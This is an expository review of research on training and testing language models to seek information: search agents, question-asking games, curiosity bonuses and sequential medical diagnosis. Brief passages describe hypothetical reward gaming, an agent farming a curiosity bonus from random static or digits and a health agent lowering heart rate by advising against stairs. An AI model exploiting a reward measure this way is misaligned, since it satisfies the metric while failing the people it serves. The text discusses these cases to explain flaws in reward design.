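Companies now train research agents on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says its agent learned to search, click, scroll and combine information from many websites through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had known answers. Others were open-ended, and a reasoning model graded the results against a list of criteria. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) likewise attributes the skill of Google's agent to multi-step reinforcement learning for search, and describes the agent as writing queries, reading the results, identifying gaps in its knowledge and searching again. The agent scored 66.1%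 on DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 research tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Haas and Basu Mallick don't report a score for the same model without the search training, so we can't tell how much that training contributed. By April 2026, Google had two successors built on a newer model (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*).

Rewarding only the final answer becomes less efficient as investigations get longer. If nine searches out of ten were useless but the answer was right, training makes all ten more likely. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares ways to construct a reward for individual retrievals and to decide which step receives it. To keep the comparison fair, the harness runs only the first query in each search call. Although the prompt allows unlimited searches, the harness also stops the model after four turns, so the model can't learn a ten-step investigation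 whatever the reward.

### Practice on many kinds of problem

A model that learns to search Wikipedia may not have learned to seek information in other settings. To teach inquiry more generally, developers can train a model on many otherwise unrelated tasks in which it starts without the information it needs. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) proposed this for neural networks before current language models existed, noting that games such as Twenty Questions, Battleship and Hangman seem designed to train efficient information seeking. Its tasks limited both the number of turns and what an agent could find out in each one, so that only efficient questioning would succeed.

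In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a method they call Paprika. They built ten groups of text tasks, including Twenty Questions, Battleship, Wordle, murder mysteries and customer service calls, in which the model had to take several turns and use the replies. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, made 20 attempts at most tasks, with settings that encouraged variety. The researchers took the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns and paired it with a worse one chosen at random. They then trained the model to imitate the better attempts and to prefer them to the worse ones.

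Paprika favours quick successes, so a pointless question counts against an attempt, unlike in *STaR-GATE*. It also avoids training the model to imitate a better-informed writer, because the model learns from its own attempts, made with only the information it will have when it is used.

Training used about 22,500 attempts, counting each pair once. Averaged over the ten groups, the success rate rose by 47% of its original value, and the model needed fewer turns. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed.

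The claim that the model learned something general depends on its performance on kinds of task it hadn't practised. In one group of tasks, the model has 20 tries on a set of slot-machine arms and must then name the best one. A good player drops weak arms early and spends the remaining tries on the likely winners. Training on only the other nine groups raised the model's success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. This result is narrow because the test used only one configuration of arms. Training on the other groups barely helped with Mastermind, where the player has to work out a hidden four-digit code. The model seems to have learned habits that carry over to some problems, but it is hard to predict which ones.

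Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, trained a model to choose better questions. A student model with 7 billion weights gets a mathematics or programming problem that it usually fails, and can ask five questions of a teacher model with 72 billion weights. The teacher must not give away the answer. For each turn of the training data, the researchers generated several candidate questions, got the teacher's reply to each, and measured how often the student could then solve the problem. They used the question with the highest score as the preferred example and the others as rejected examples.

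The headline gain is 54.7 percentage points in mathematics, but it compares the trained student's first question with that of an untrained student who also had less help. In a fairer comparison, where both students first attempt the problem and get feedback, training adds 7 to 11 points on average, depending on the student and on which model proposed the candidate questions. Training mostly helps students solve problems with fewer questions. After one question, one student solved 79.6% of the problems with training and 48.9% without. After five questions, it solved 95.3% with training and 90.5% without.

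The mathematics students were probably not gathering information, because each problem already contained everything needed to solve it. The researchers tested the students by asking for the answer alone, without written reasoning, whereas a conversation gives a student room to reason. In a separate experiment, the results were almost the same when the teacher was another copy of the student, and Ambati and colleagues suggest that conversational reasoning explains more of the benefit than the teacher's strength does.

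Programming is a better test because the teacher's strength mattered there. The two larger teachers helped the student, and the two smaller ones made it worse. But training the students to ask better questions raised only one student's programming score, by 5 to 7 points, and had no statistically significant effect on the other's. So a question's effect on the task is a workable training signal, but this experiment is only modest evidence that training on it teaches a model to find out what it doesn't know.

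### Rewards for learning itself

In all of these methods, the model gets a reward for information only if it helps with a task. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long experimented with rewarding discovery for its own sake, usually by adding a bonus, b, to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + β × b

where β sets how much the bonus counts. In the prediction-error version, a second network tries to predict what the agent will observe next, and the bonus is the size of its mistake:

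b = ‖ŝ − s‖²

where ŝ is the predicted observation and s the actual one. For text, a natural equivalent is −log₂ p(s), the number of bits of surprise. This is the same quantity that next-token prediction tries to lower, but here the agent earns more when it is high. The predictor keeps learning, so the bonus for any familiar place shrinks and the agent has to go somewhere new.

In the count-based version, the bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a given state:

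b = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Tajwar and colleagues used a relative of this formula to decide which tasks their model should practise. For each group of tasks, k, their training program calculated

θ_k = (average learning potential of group k) + √(2 log n / n_k)

where n_k is how often the program had chosen the group and n is the total number of choices. After 100 choices, the second term is 1.52 for a group chosen four times and 0.38 for one chosen 64 times, so neglected groups get another chance. The learning potential is high when the model's attempts at a task vary a lot in success, because then there is something to learn from the difference. On Twenty Questions, choosing tasks this way raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points more than choosing them at random. The training program did this exploring,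 though, and the model had no say in what it practised.

It is well known that an agent can collect either bonus forever by watching random static on a television. Nobody can predict the next screen, so the prediction error never falls, and each screen is new, so its count never rises above one. In 2018 Burda and colleagues put such a television in a virtual maze, with an action that changed the channel, and found that it greatly slowed an agent that was learning from prediction errors. A language model with the same kind of bonus could run a program that prints random digits. Each digit carries about 3.3 bits of surprise, so a thousand of them would earn a larger bonus than almost any real discovery.

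A better bonus rewards improvement in the predictions:

b = (error before learning from the observation) − (error afterwards)

The researchers have to measure both errors on fresh observations from the same source, because otherwise the predictor could score well by memorizing. The difference between the errors is then zero for random digits, but for two lamps with unknown wiring it is positive until the agent has worked out the wiring. The bonus therefore distinguishes uncertainty that evidence can remove from uncertainty due to chance. Output probabilities alone don't make that distinction. The bonus is harder to calculate, though, and it still rewards learning that nobody needs. For example, an agent could keep earning it for months by getting better at predicting the spelling habits of one obscure web forum.

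Tajwar and colleagues reject this kind of curiosity for their purpose, despite their paper's title. They want an agent to gather only the information a task requires, since further exploration takes time.

Attempts to give language models such bonuses have mostly been narrower than the name suggests. In 2025, Dai, Song and colleagues proposed a bonus for responses to which the model itself had given a low probability. This encourages it to try unusual solutions to mathematics problems, but it brings in no outside evidence. In the same year, Wan and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for turns that improved its prediction of what kind of person it was talking to, which is much closer to inquiry. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, includes a simpler incentive:

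search reward = min(number of searches / 6, 1)

An agent that makes three searches gets half of this reward, and one that makes six or more gets all of it. The cap removes any reason to search endlessly, but six useless searches earn as much as six good ones. Only the rest of the reward, which depends on the report, can differ between them. Rewarding the number of searches doesn't reward learning, but it may get a model to start searching when it otherwise wouldn't, which the keyhole example suggests is sometimes necessary.

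### Long lives and rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue for a larger change in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They propose agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than from the short, separate episodes used in most training. These agents would act in the world as well as in conversation, and their rewards would come from the effects of their actions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity rather than from a rater's judgment of whether its advice sounds good.

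Longer streams would make more kinds of inquiry worthwhile. Suppose a health agent could spend a week testing which of two exercise plans suits its user, losing 1 unit of reward during the test but gaining 0.1 a day from then on. If its episode ends after the test week, it should never run the test. If the stream continues for 100 more days, the agent gains 10 units after losing 1. Search-R1's episodes are long enough for a few searches, but each episode starts afresh, so anything learned about how to search a difficult archive is of no use for the next question.

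Rewards from the world would also help correct raters' mistakes. If a rater wrongly believes that a plan won't work, they will mark it down, and the model will never learn that the plan was good. Measuring the plan's results can show that the rater was wrong. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user would still set the goal and could say when the agent was measuring the wrong thing. The user's experience can also be one of the results that count, as when someone eats a cake and reports how it tasted.

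The essay is a proposal and doesn't test such an agent against one trained in short episodes. The hardest requirement to meet is probably getting feedback quickly enough. Search-R1 could train on thousands of questions because searching a stored copy of Wikipedia takes moments and changes nothing. A person's resting heart rate takes weeks to change and can change for many reasons, and the agent could harm the person while it learns. It is also easy to improve a measurement without achieving its purpose. An agent rewarded for a low heart rate might advise someone never to climb stairs. Until agents can learn a lot from a few real trials, they will probably have to do most of their training in simulations or on tasks that can be checked quickly, which is roughly what developers already do.

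### Whether the model needs to keep learning

Silver and Sutton's agent would remember what it had found out. A language model can do this without changing its weights if the harness keeps notes. WebGPT already depended on such notes, because it started every step with a fresh context and its only record of earlier steps was a written summary.

Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues (2026), in *Context Training with Active Information Seeking*, tested how much notes can help Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, while its weights stay frozen. One copy of the model attempted tasks using a stored collection of notes. Another read the results, looked for what was missing, and edited the notes. In some versions, the second copy could also search Wikipedia and browse the web. The researchers developed each collection from only about a hundred examples and held back others to check whether the edits helped.

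In one set of tasks, the model translated from English into five languages it handled poorly, including Chokwe and Buginese. The scores measure overlap with human translations, averaged over the five languages.

| Method | Without web access | With web access |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 26.31 | – |
| One set of notes, edited repeatedly | 31.13 | 29.68 |
| Several competing sets, with the worst discarded | 31.31 | 34.51 |

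Web access made the simple method worse. In one run on Chokwe, the score collapsed after an edit of about 200 tokens and did not recover in more than a hundred further editing steps. Searching helped only with the more careful method, which tested several edits on the held-back examples and kept the best, or kept the original if no edit did better. This method scored 2.57 points higher than the best method without web access, which stored the model's own best answers as examples.

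This result separates gathering information from deciding what to keep. The model could search in both versions, but on its own it didn't reliably recognise which findings were harmful. The harness identified them by testing each change. The model's weights didn't change, so it would start on a sixth language no better at searching than before.

Notes have advantages over weights because people can read them, undo a bad edit and give them to another model. Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash notes made with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the newer model's score for translation into Magahi rose from 42.80 to 52.12. Changing the weights takes more compute and can damage older abilities (catastrophic forgetting). A false claim is also much harder to find in billions of weights than in written notes.

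Lasting learning in the weights would mainly add skill. Most of the stored notes helped with only a few test items, although some general guidelines helped with nearly all. An investigator also improves in ways that are hard to write down, such as noticing sooner that a line of inquiry is leading nowhere. Paprika changed habits of this sort through training, and the model then used them in new games without further changes to its weights. An agent whose weights kept changing could go on improving at inquiry after its developers had finished training it. An agent with only notes would have to put each lesson into words, find the right note later, and have room for it in its context window.

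Developers can already let models learn from experience to some extent by collecting records of an agent's work and training on them every few months. The dispute with Sutton is therefore partly about how often the weights should change. The frequency matters most when an agent has to master something unfamiliar during one long project, because retraining afterward is too late.

None of these changes requires abandoning the transformer. WebGPT, Search-R1, Paprika and *Socratic Students* all kept the network they started with. Besides changing the reward, each let the model take actions and see their results before the reward arrived. Curiosity bonuses need an extra predictor or counter during training, which developers can remove afterwards. Notes require changes only to the harness. Continuous learning is the best case for a change in design. It might also work with an existing network,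 but it needs a training method that can run during ordinary use without erasing what the model already knows.

### Which stage of training deserves the credit

A research agent today that follows a clue through ten websites shows that a network trained on text prediction can inquire. But if the agent has also had reinforcement learning on search tasks, we can't tell from its success whether the network could have done this after training on prediction and human approval alone, which is what the critics' argument is about.

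Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, so we cannot safely conclude that it created the ability either. Tajwar and colleagues say that Paprika would do worse without a good starting model, because that model has to produce some good attempts within a reasonable number of tries. Nakano and colleagues call pretrained models crucial because reading comprehension and answer writing came from pretraining. An untrained network would produce random tokens and almost never a valid query, so the reward would have almost nothing to strengthen. This may also partly explain why the standard reinforcement learning algorithms did so badly with the blicket detector in Yiu and colleagues' study, even though they learned by acting.

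In Search-R1, training on human approval was not needed for learning to search, though it may have saved time. Jin and colleagues trained both base models and versions that had already learned to follow instructions. The instruction-following versions started with higher scores and improved faster, but both kinds reached about the same reward by the end of training. In the final tests, the 7-billion-weight base model scored 43.1% to the instruction-following version's 38.5% with one reinforcement learning algorithm, and 35.0% to 39.6% with another.

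Other systems are harder to interpret because their models had already been through several stages of training before the one being studied. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* describes a search agent trained purely by reinforcement learning, but the model it started from had already been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Ai2's *DR Tulu*, an open research agent, learned from examples of information seeking before it learned from rewards. OpenAI's deep research agent began as an early version of o3, itself a reasoning model.

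Even a new base model no longer shows what text prediction alone can teach without influence from earlier reward training, because the web now contains many published records of agents searching, running tests and correcting themselves. A model can learn this pattern by predicting such text. If it then investigates well with no further training, text prediction was enough for that model, but some of the text it learned from would exist only because developers had rewarded earlier models for investigating.

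A better experiment would start with a base model whose training text ended before such records were common. The researchers would give it a search tool and a few examples of the format, then let it attempt each problem perhaps 100 times. They would count how many attempts contained a sensible investigation, whether or not the answer was right. They would then train one copy on human ratings of single responses, another on ratings of finished investigations, and a third on correct answers, using the same problems and amount of computation for each. If a few of the base model's attempts already contained good investigations, the later training would mostly have made an existing ability reliable. If good investigations appeared only in the second and third copies, the critics would be right that text prediction and ratings of single responses don't teach a model to investigate.

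## Choosing an informative question when the goal is given

Researchers can test how well a trained model chooses questions when given a goal. Guessing games are the simplest tests because the researcher knows every possible answer.

### Measuring a question in bits

If the target is one of N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty about it, which researchers call entropy, is

H = log₂ N

If the possibilities have unequal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

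EIG(q) = H − Σ P(a) × H(after answer a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a.

Suppose the target is one of 40 equally likely cities, so H = log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. A question whose answer is "yes" for 20 of them leaves 20 cities either way. Since log₂ 20 = 4.32, the question yields 1 bit, the most a yes/no question can yield on average. If the answer is "yes" for only 10 cities, a "yes" yields 2 bits and a "no" yields 0.42, but "no" is three times as likely, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. "Is it Tokyo?" yields all 5.32 bits if the answer is "yes", which happens one time in 40, and 0.04 bits otherwise, so its expected gain is about 0.17 bits.

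Five yes/no answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities and six can distinguish 64, so even a perfect player may need six questions to identify the city. If the game ends only when the player names the city, the worst case is seven turns and the best possible average is 5.8.

### Forty cities, with and without a list

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had models play this game with the world's 40 most populous cities. A seeker, the model under test, asks yes/no questions, and an oracle that knows the city answers them. After each answer, a pruner removes the cities it rules out from the list of candidates. The question's information gain is the resulting fall in the list's entropy. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, played both the oracle and the pruner. Each seeker played every city three times, for 120 games per condition,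 with at most 30 turns per game.

The seeker received the pruner's current list at every turn in one condition and only the conversation so far in the other. Some models also wrote out their reasoning before each question.

| Seeker | Written reasoning | Wins with list | Turns with list | Wins without list | Turns without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 100% | 9.33 | 81% | 18.65 |
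| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 16.02 | 8% | 29.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 8.86 | 94% | 15.82 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 100% | 7.95 | 10% | 29.13 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 100% | 7.12 | 93% | 14.88 |

With the list in view, Qwen3-30B Thinking needed only 1.3 turns more than a perfect player. Qwen3-8B without reasoning was much worse. It won 77% of its games within 30 turns, while a program that read out the names on the original list in order would win 75%.

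Without the list, Qwen3-30B Thinking took about twice as many turns, probably because it had trouble keeping track of which cities were still possible. When the pruner keeps track, the seeker only has to find a question that divides the list. Without the pruner, the seeker also has to work out from the earlier answers which cities remain, and it can do this in its written reasoning. This fits the results for Qwen3-8B, whose win rate rose from 8% to 94% with reasoning.

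But the list also told the seeker which 40 cities were in the game. The published instructions mention only a secret target city, so a seeker without the list had to consider every city in the world. With 10,000 equally likely cities, its uncertainty would be 13.3 bits, and an average of 14.88 turns would be close to perfect play. A real player would guess that large cities were more likely, so the truth is probably in between. Showing the list only at the start would separate the two explanations.

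The 8% is also a misleading measure of Qwen3-8B's questions. Over a whole game, they yielded an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which typically leaves one or two cities on the pruner's list. The model gained information slowly, at 0.17 bits per turn, but it usually had almost enough to win and still didn't name the city. The seeker's instructions to avoid questions that reveal the specific target may have contributed to this, since naming the target was the only way to win.

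Pedrozo and colleagues also examined the questions that the reasoning models considered before choosing one. Without the list, Qwen3-30B Thinking considered about eight per turn and chose the best of them only 25% of the time. The chosen question gained 0.43 bits on average and the best one 0.88. This suggests that the model thinks of better questions than it asks, but the researchers scored each question by the gain it would have brought in that game, so a lucky guess such as "Is it Tokyo?" scores highly when the city is Tokyo. With the list, the best questions averaged 1.40 bits, more than any yes/no question can be expected to gain, so luck must account for part of the gap.

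Llama 3.1 is the closest of these models to the kind the critics describe, since its developers followed next-token prediction mainly with imitation and training on preferences. It won 81% of its games without the list or written reasoning. (Paprika, the version of the same model that Tajwar and colleagues trained on text games, gained slightly more per turn but won 78%.) This is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, but it isn't decisive, because the model had to apply a good strategy, not discover one. Training text contains many such games, and the instructions told the seeker to aim to eliminate about half the remaining possibilities.

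### Asking well and using the answer

In the city game, information is useful only for naming the city. Battleship adds a second decision, because the player can shoot at a square instead of asking a question. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* uses a two-player version. A captain, who sees only part of an 8-by-8 board, may ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots. A spotter, who sees the whole board, answers the questions.

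Spotters make mistakes, which lowers the value of every question. If a spotter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", the expected information gain is

EIG = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability x. With ε = 0.1, a question that splits the possible boards evenly is worth 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits instead of 1. A single wrong answer in ten removes almost half the value of the best question.

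The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people recruited online, and had three models play the same 18 boards. GPT-5 did at least as well as the average person. Like the human players, it used about eight questions per game, rarely asked something that the board or an earlier answer had already settled, and saved some questions for later. GPT-4o and the small model Llama 4 Scout used nearly all of the 15 questions allowed, usually at the start, and 14.6% and 18.5% of their questions, respectively, could not have given them new information. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), by the same group, had already found that older models asked many redundant questions, and that a model given an image of the board did no better than methods without one.

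The researchers then helped the models with a program that keeps a large sample of boards consistent with the answers so far. The program can pick the most informative of several questions the model has proposed, pick the square most likely to hold a ship, and decide whether to ask or shoot. To make the last decision, it compares the best shot's chance of a hit now with the average chance for the best shot after one more question. If those chances are 40% and 50%, the program discounts the 50% slightly, to 47.5%, and asks.

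Better questions alone raised the weaker models' scores for accurate shooting by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models couldn't turn the answers into good shots. With all three kinds of help, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76. It beat the human players in 82% of comparisons on the same board, up from 8%, and beat unaided GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

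The whole system produced those wins, since the program reasoned about the boards and the model mostly put questions into words. GPT-5's results are more relevant to what a model can do by itself. Neither the program's choice of question nor its choice of square significantly improved GPT-5's play, so GPT-5 may already have been doing something equivalent. A model can also beat the human players without being close to perfect, because people who play for about an hour for a small payment don't ask the most informative questions available.

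### Calculating the gain outside the model

A program can list possible Battleship boards because the rules define them, but it can't do this when the hidden thing might be any animal or celebrity. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) have the language model suggest the possibilities and a program do the arithmetic.

In their version of Twenty Questions, the model first suggests a varied set of things the target could be. The program then has the model check each suggestion against every earlier answer and discards those that conflict. Next, the model proposes several questions, and for each remaining possibility it gives the probability of a "yes". From these probabilities the program calculates

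EIG(q) = (entropy of the answer) − (average entropy of the answer if the target were known)

which is equal to the earlier formula. It asks the question with the highest value and starts again with the new answer.

The second term matters when a question is hard to answer even for someone who knows the target. Suppose the target is a man born in the 20th century, and the remaining possibilities include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Hugh Laurie. The illustrative information gain is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits for "Is this person European?" and 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits for "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" The answers to both questions are about equally unpredictable, but even someone who knows the target is Obama can't say which kind of metal he prefers, so the answer to the second question would reveal almost nothing about who the target is.

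The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right target at the end of the game, as percentages of 100 targets in each group.

| Who chooses the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model, after written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| The model, from the program's shortlist | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| The program, without checking possibilities against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
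| The program, with that check | 93 | 86 | 64 |

In the fourth row, on animals and things, an exact calculation based on an unchecked set of possibilities did worse than letting the model choose its questions freely. Choudhury and colleagues found that models often suggested targets that contradicted what they had already learned, and became overconfident too early. Both problems grew as the conversation got longer. As in Battleship, the models were worse at keeping track of what the answers implied than at coming up with questions.

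The researchers mainly compared their method with an earlier one that simply picks the question dividing the possibilities most evenly, which scored 83, 63 and 40 with GPT-4o. They didn't test people. Perfect play is a much higher standard, at least when the possibilities are known in advance, because twenty evenly dividing questions can distinguish about a million things, far more than the number of animals most people could name. GPT-4o is also an old model, and none of the models in the main comparison was trained to reason at length, so the results are better evidence of why the method works than of what current models need.

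### Finding the one missing fact

Most sensible questions in a guessing game rule something out, but other problems lack one particular fact, and asking about anything else may not help. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) is a test built from such problems. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has left. The answer is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the number she started with and x₁ is the number she ate. The problem already gives x₁ as 1, so the model should ask for x₀.

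In the logic problems, the model gets some facts about an imaginary person called Alice and rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". It must choose which further fact would settle whether she has some other property. Searching backwards from that property works well. In the planning problems, the starting positions of stacked blocks are partly hidden, and the model must choose which position it needs to know to find the shortest way to rearrange them.

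Models from 2024 and early 2025 did very well on school mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a right question for 91% of the word problems and 98% of the problems written as equations. The best scores were much lower on logic (50%) and planning (47%). These scores are still far better than chance, since the logic problems averaged about 38 options and the planning problems about 46, but a simple search program that looked ten steps deep scored 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning. The study does not compare the models with people.

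Li and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they couldn't solve the problems even with the missing fact. They supplied the fact, noted which problems each model then solved, and recalculated its question scores on only those problems. The scores on logic problems hardly changed. This is limited evidence that finding the missing fact is a separate skill, because the answers were only true or false and a model had to solve just one completed version of a problem for it to count, so guessing would often be enough. One version of Gemini met this standard on all 1,150 logic problems.

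A correct plan is much harder to guess, so the planning results are better evidence. The same Gemini model chose the right question for 47% of all the planning problems, and for only 54% of those it could solve when nothing was missing. Training on complete problems with checkable answers could easily produce a model that can solve a problem but often can't identify what is missing from it, because such training rewards the solution and never requires the model to find out what the solution depends on.

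### Diagnosing a patient one step at a time

Medical diagnosis involves these difficulties, and each answer also costs money. A doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests are worth ordering, and when to stop. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system that makes these decisions, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it correctly diagnosed 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

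Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version in detail in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The system starts with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils who hasn't improved on antibiotics. It can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. A third model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

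MAI-DxO is a harness in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks that the requests are valid and consistent. After a debate, the panel agrees on what to do next. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that earlier medical models typically received all the symptoms and results at once, so they didn't have to decide what to find out.

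The researchers priced tests from a large American health system's 2023 list and charged $300 for each visit, however many questions it included, so asking another question during a visit was free. This made a large difference for a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel first asked whether the patient had drunk any hand sanitizer. The patient admitted it, a test supported the diagnosis, and the total came to $795.

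| Who made the diagnosis (2025 version) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3, which scored 78.6% with a short prompt and no panel. Adding the panel without a budget raised this by about three points, which was not statistically significant, but cut costs by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report on the newer study, notes that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases. Without the panel, o3 chose its own questions and tests, though expensively. But o3 has also had reinforcement learning, so its result doesn't test the critics'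 argument.

The comparison with physicians is harder to interpret. Twenty-one generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources because they might have found the answers in the published cases. The newer study relaxed this restriction. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than a doctor: Microsoft unveils its medical diagnosis tool MAI-DxO"), reports that the physicians were 22% accurate without reference materials and 36% accurate with textbooks and internet searches. This Korean news report also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard.

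Even a fair comparison of accuracy wouldn't show who asks better questions. The budgeted panel spent somewhat less than the physicians did and was right four times as often, but that may be because it knew more about rare diseases. One way to find out would be to give the model the physicians' findings. If it diagnosed most cases correctly from them, the physicians had asked good enough questions but lacked the knowledge to interpret the answers. If it did badly with their findings and well with its own, its advantage would lie in what it chose to find out.

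### What the tester supplies

In all these tests, the player knows from the start that something is hidden, what kind of thing it is, and whom to ask. None of the 304 patients in the medical cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so a system that always looks for a serious disease loses no accuracy by doing so. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often it would diagnose an illness that wasn't there. The prices discourage needless medical tests, but they don't include pain, risk or a week's wait for a result.

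The answerer is also unusually helpful. The gatekeeper has the whole case file and replies in medical language, while a real patient may get tired, forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to mention the hand sanitizer. The Battleship program allows for wrong answers, but it uses the same error rate for every spotter and doesn't learn which ones to trust, as a good investigator would with informants.

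The gatekeeper can also supply results that nobody recorded. When Nori and colleagues had it reply that a test was unavailable, this revealed that the original doctors hadn't needed the test, so the researchers let it invent a plausible result that fit the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found that none gave away the diagnosis. Still, the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result, so an unusual test may look more informative in the simulation than it would be in a hospital.

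Such choices can affect when a model stops asking. In *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, Li, Li and Li (2026) studied released conversations from another medical test, whose simulator does tell the model when it has no relevant information. They point out that the stopping point depends on the model, the simulator's replies and the rules of the exchange, and that these influences are hard to separate using overall scores. A model that stops after three questions may have judged its evidence sufficient, or may have learned from the replies that this simulator has no more relevant information.

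Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its recommendations with those of physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better with the system. A hospital study can replace the gatekeeper with real patients and laboratories, and can include people who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong. The system will still start with a patient who has come for a diagnosis, so someone else will already have decided there is a question to answer.

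## Learning unknown rules by acting

Often there is nobody to ask, and an agent can find out how something works only by trying it. Each try provides information, but it can also bring reward or harm. Researchers call it exploration when an agent acts to learn, and exploitation when it does what already seems best.

A slot machine with two arms is the standard example of the conflict. Suppose the player knows that arm A pays one coin half the time. Arm B is new, and is equally likely to pay one coin 80% of the time or 10% of the time. A pull of B therefore pays 0.45 coins on average, compared with 0.5 for A, so a player with only one pull should choose A.

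With more pulls to come, the player should try B. If it pays, the probability that it is the good arm rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and each further pull of B is worth 0.72 coins. If it doesn't pay, the player can go back to A. B pays on the first pull 45% of the time, so each later pull is worth on average

0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.6

coins instead of 0.5. Trying B costs 0.05 coins and gains 0.1 on every pull afterwards. Over 100 pulls, a player who tries B once can expect about 60 coins, and one who always pulls A can expect 50. The second player never sees any evidence of the mistake.

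### Greedy players and a machine that needs two blocks

Language models were bad at this kind of choice in 2024. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play simulated slot machines, with the earlier results in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned in writing and a program summarized the results for each machine. With written reasoning but only the raw list of pulls, the models did not explore reliably. The summary added no information to the list, so part of the problem was keeping track of the results, as it was in the guessing games.

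*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) identified three faults. Models settled too early on the best action they had tried so far. Some repeated whichever action appeared most often in their context, much like the imitator that treated its own pulls as evidence. Models also often described a good strategy and then didn't follow it. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap between the strategies they described and the actions they took. This supports the view that models lacked the ability partly because their earlier training hadn't rewarded it.

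*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) also used the blicket detector, the machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Here the models placed the blocks themselves, which the models in the 2023 comparison with children could not do. If there are four blocks and the machine needs two particular ones together, it stays dark when each block is tested alone. A player who assumes that one blicket is enough will then conclude that none of the blocks is a blicket. A better strategy is to put all four on, which lights the machine, and then leave out one block at a time. The light fails only when one of the two necessary blocks is missing, so five trials identify both.

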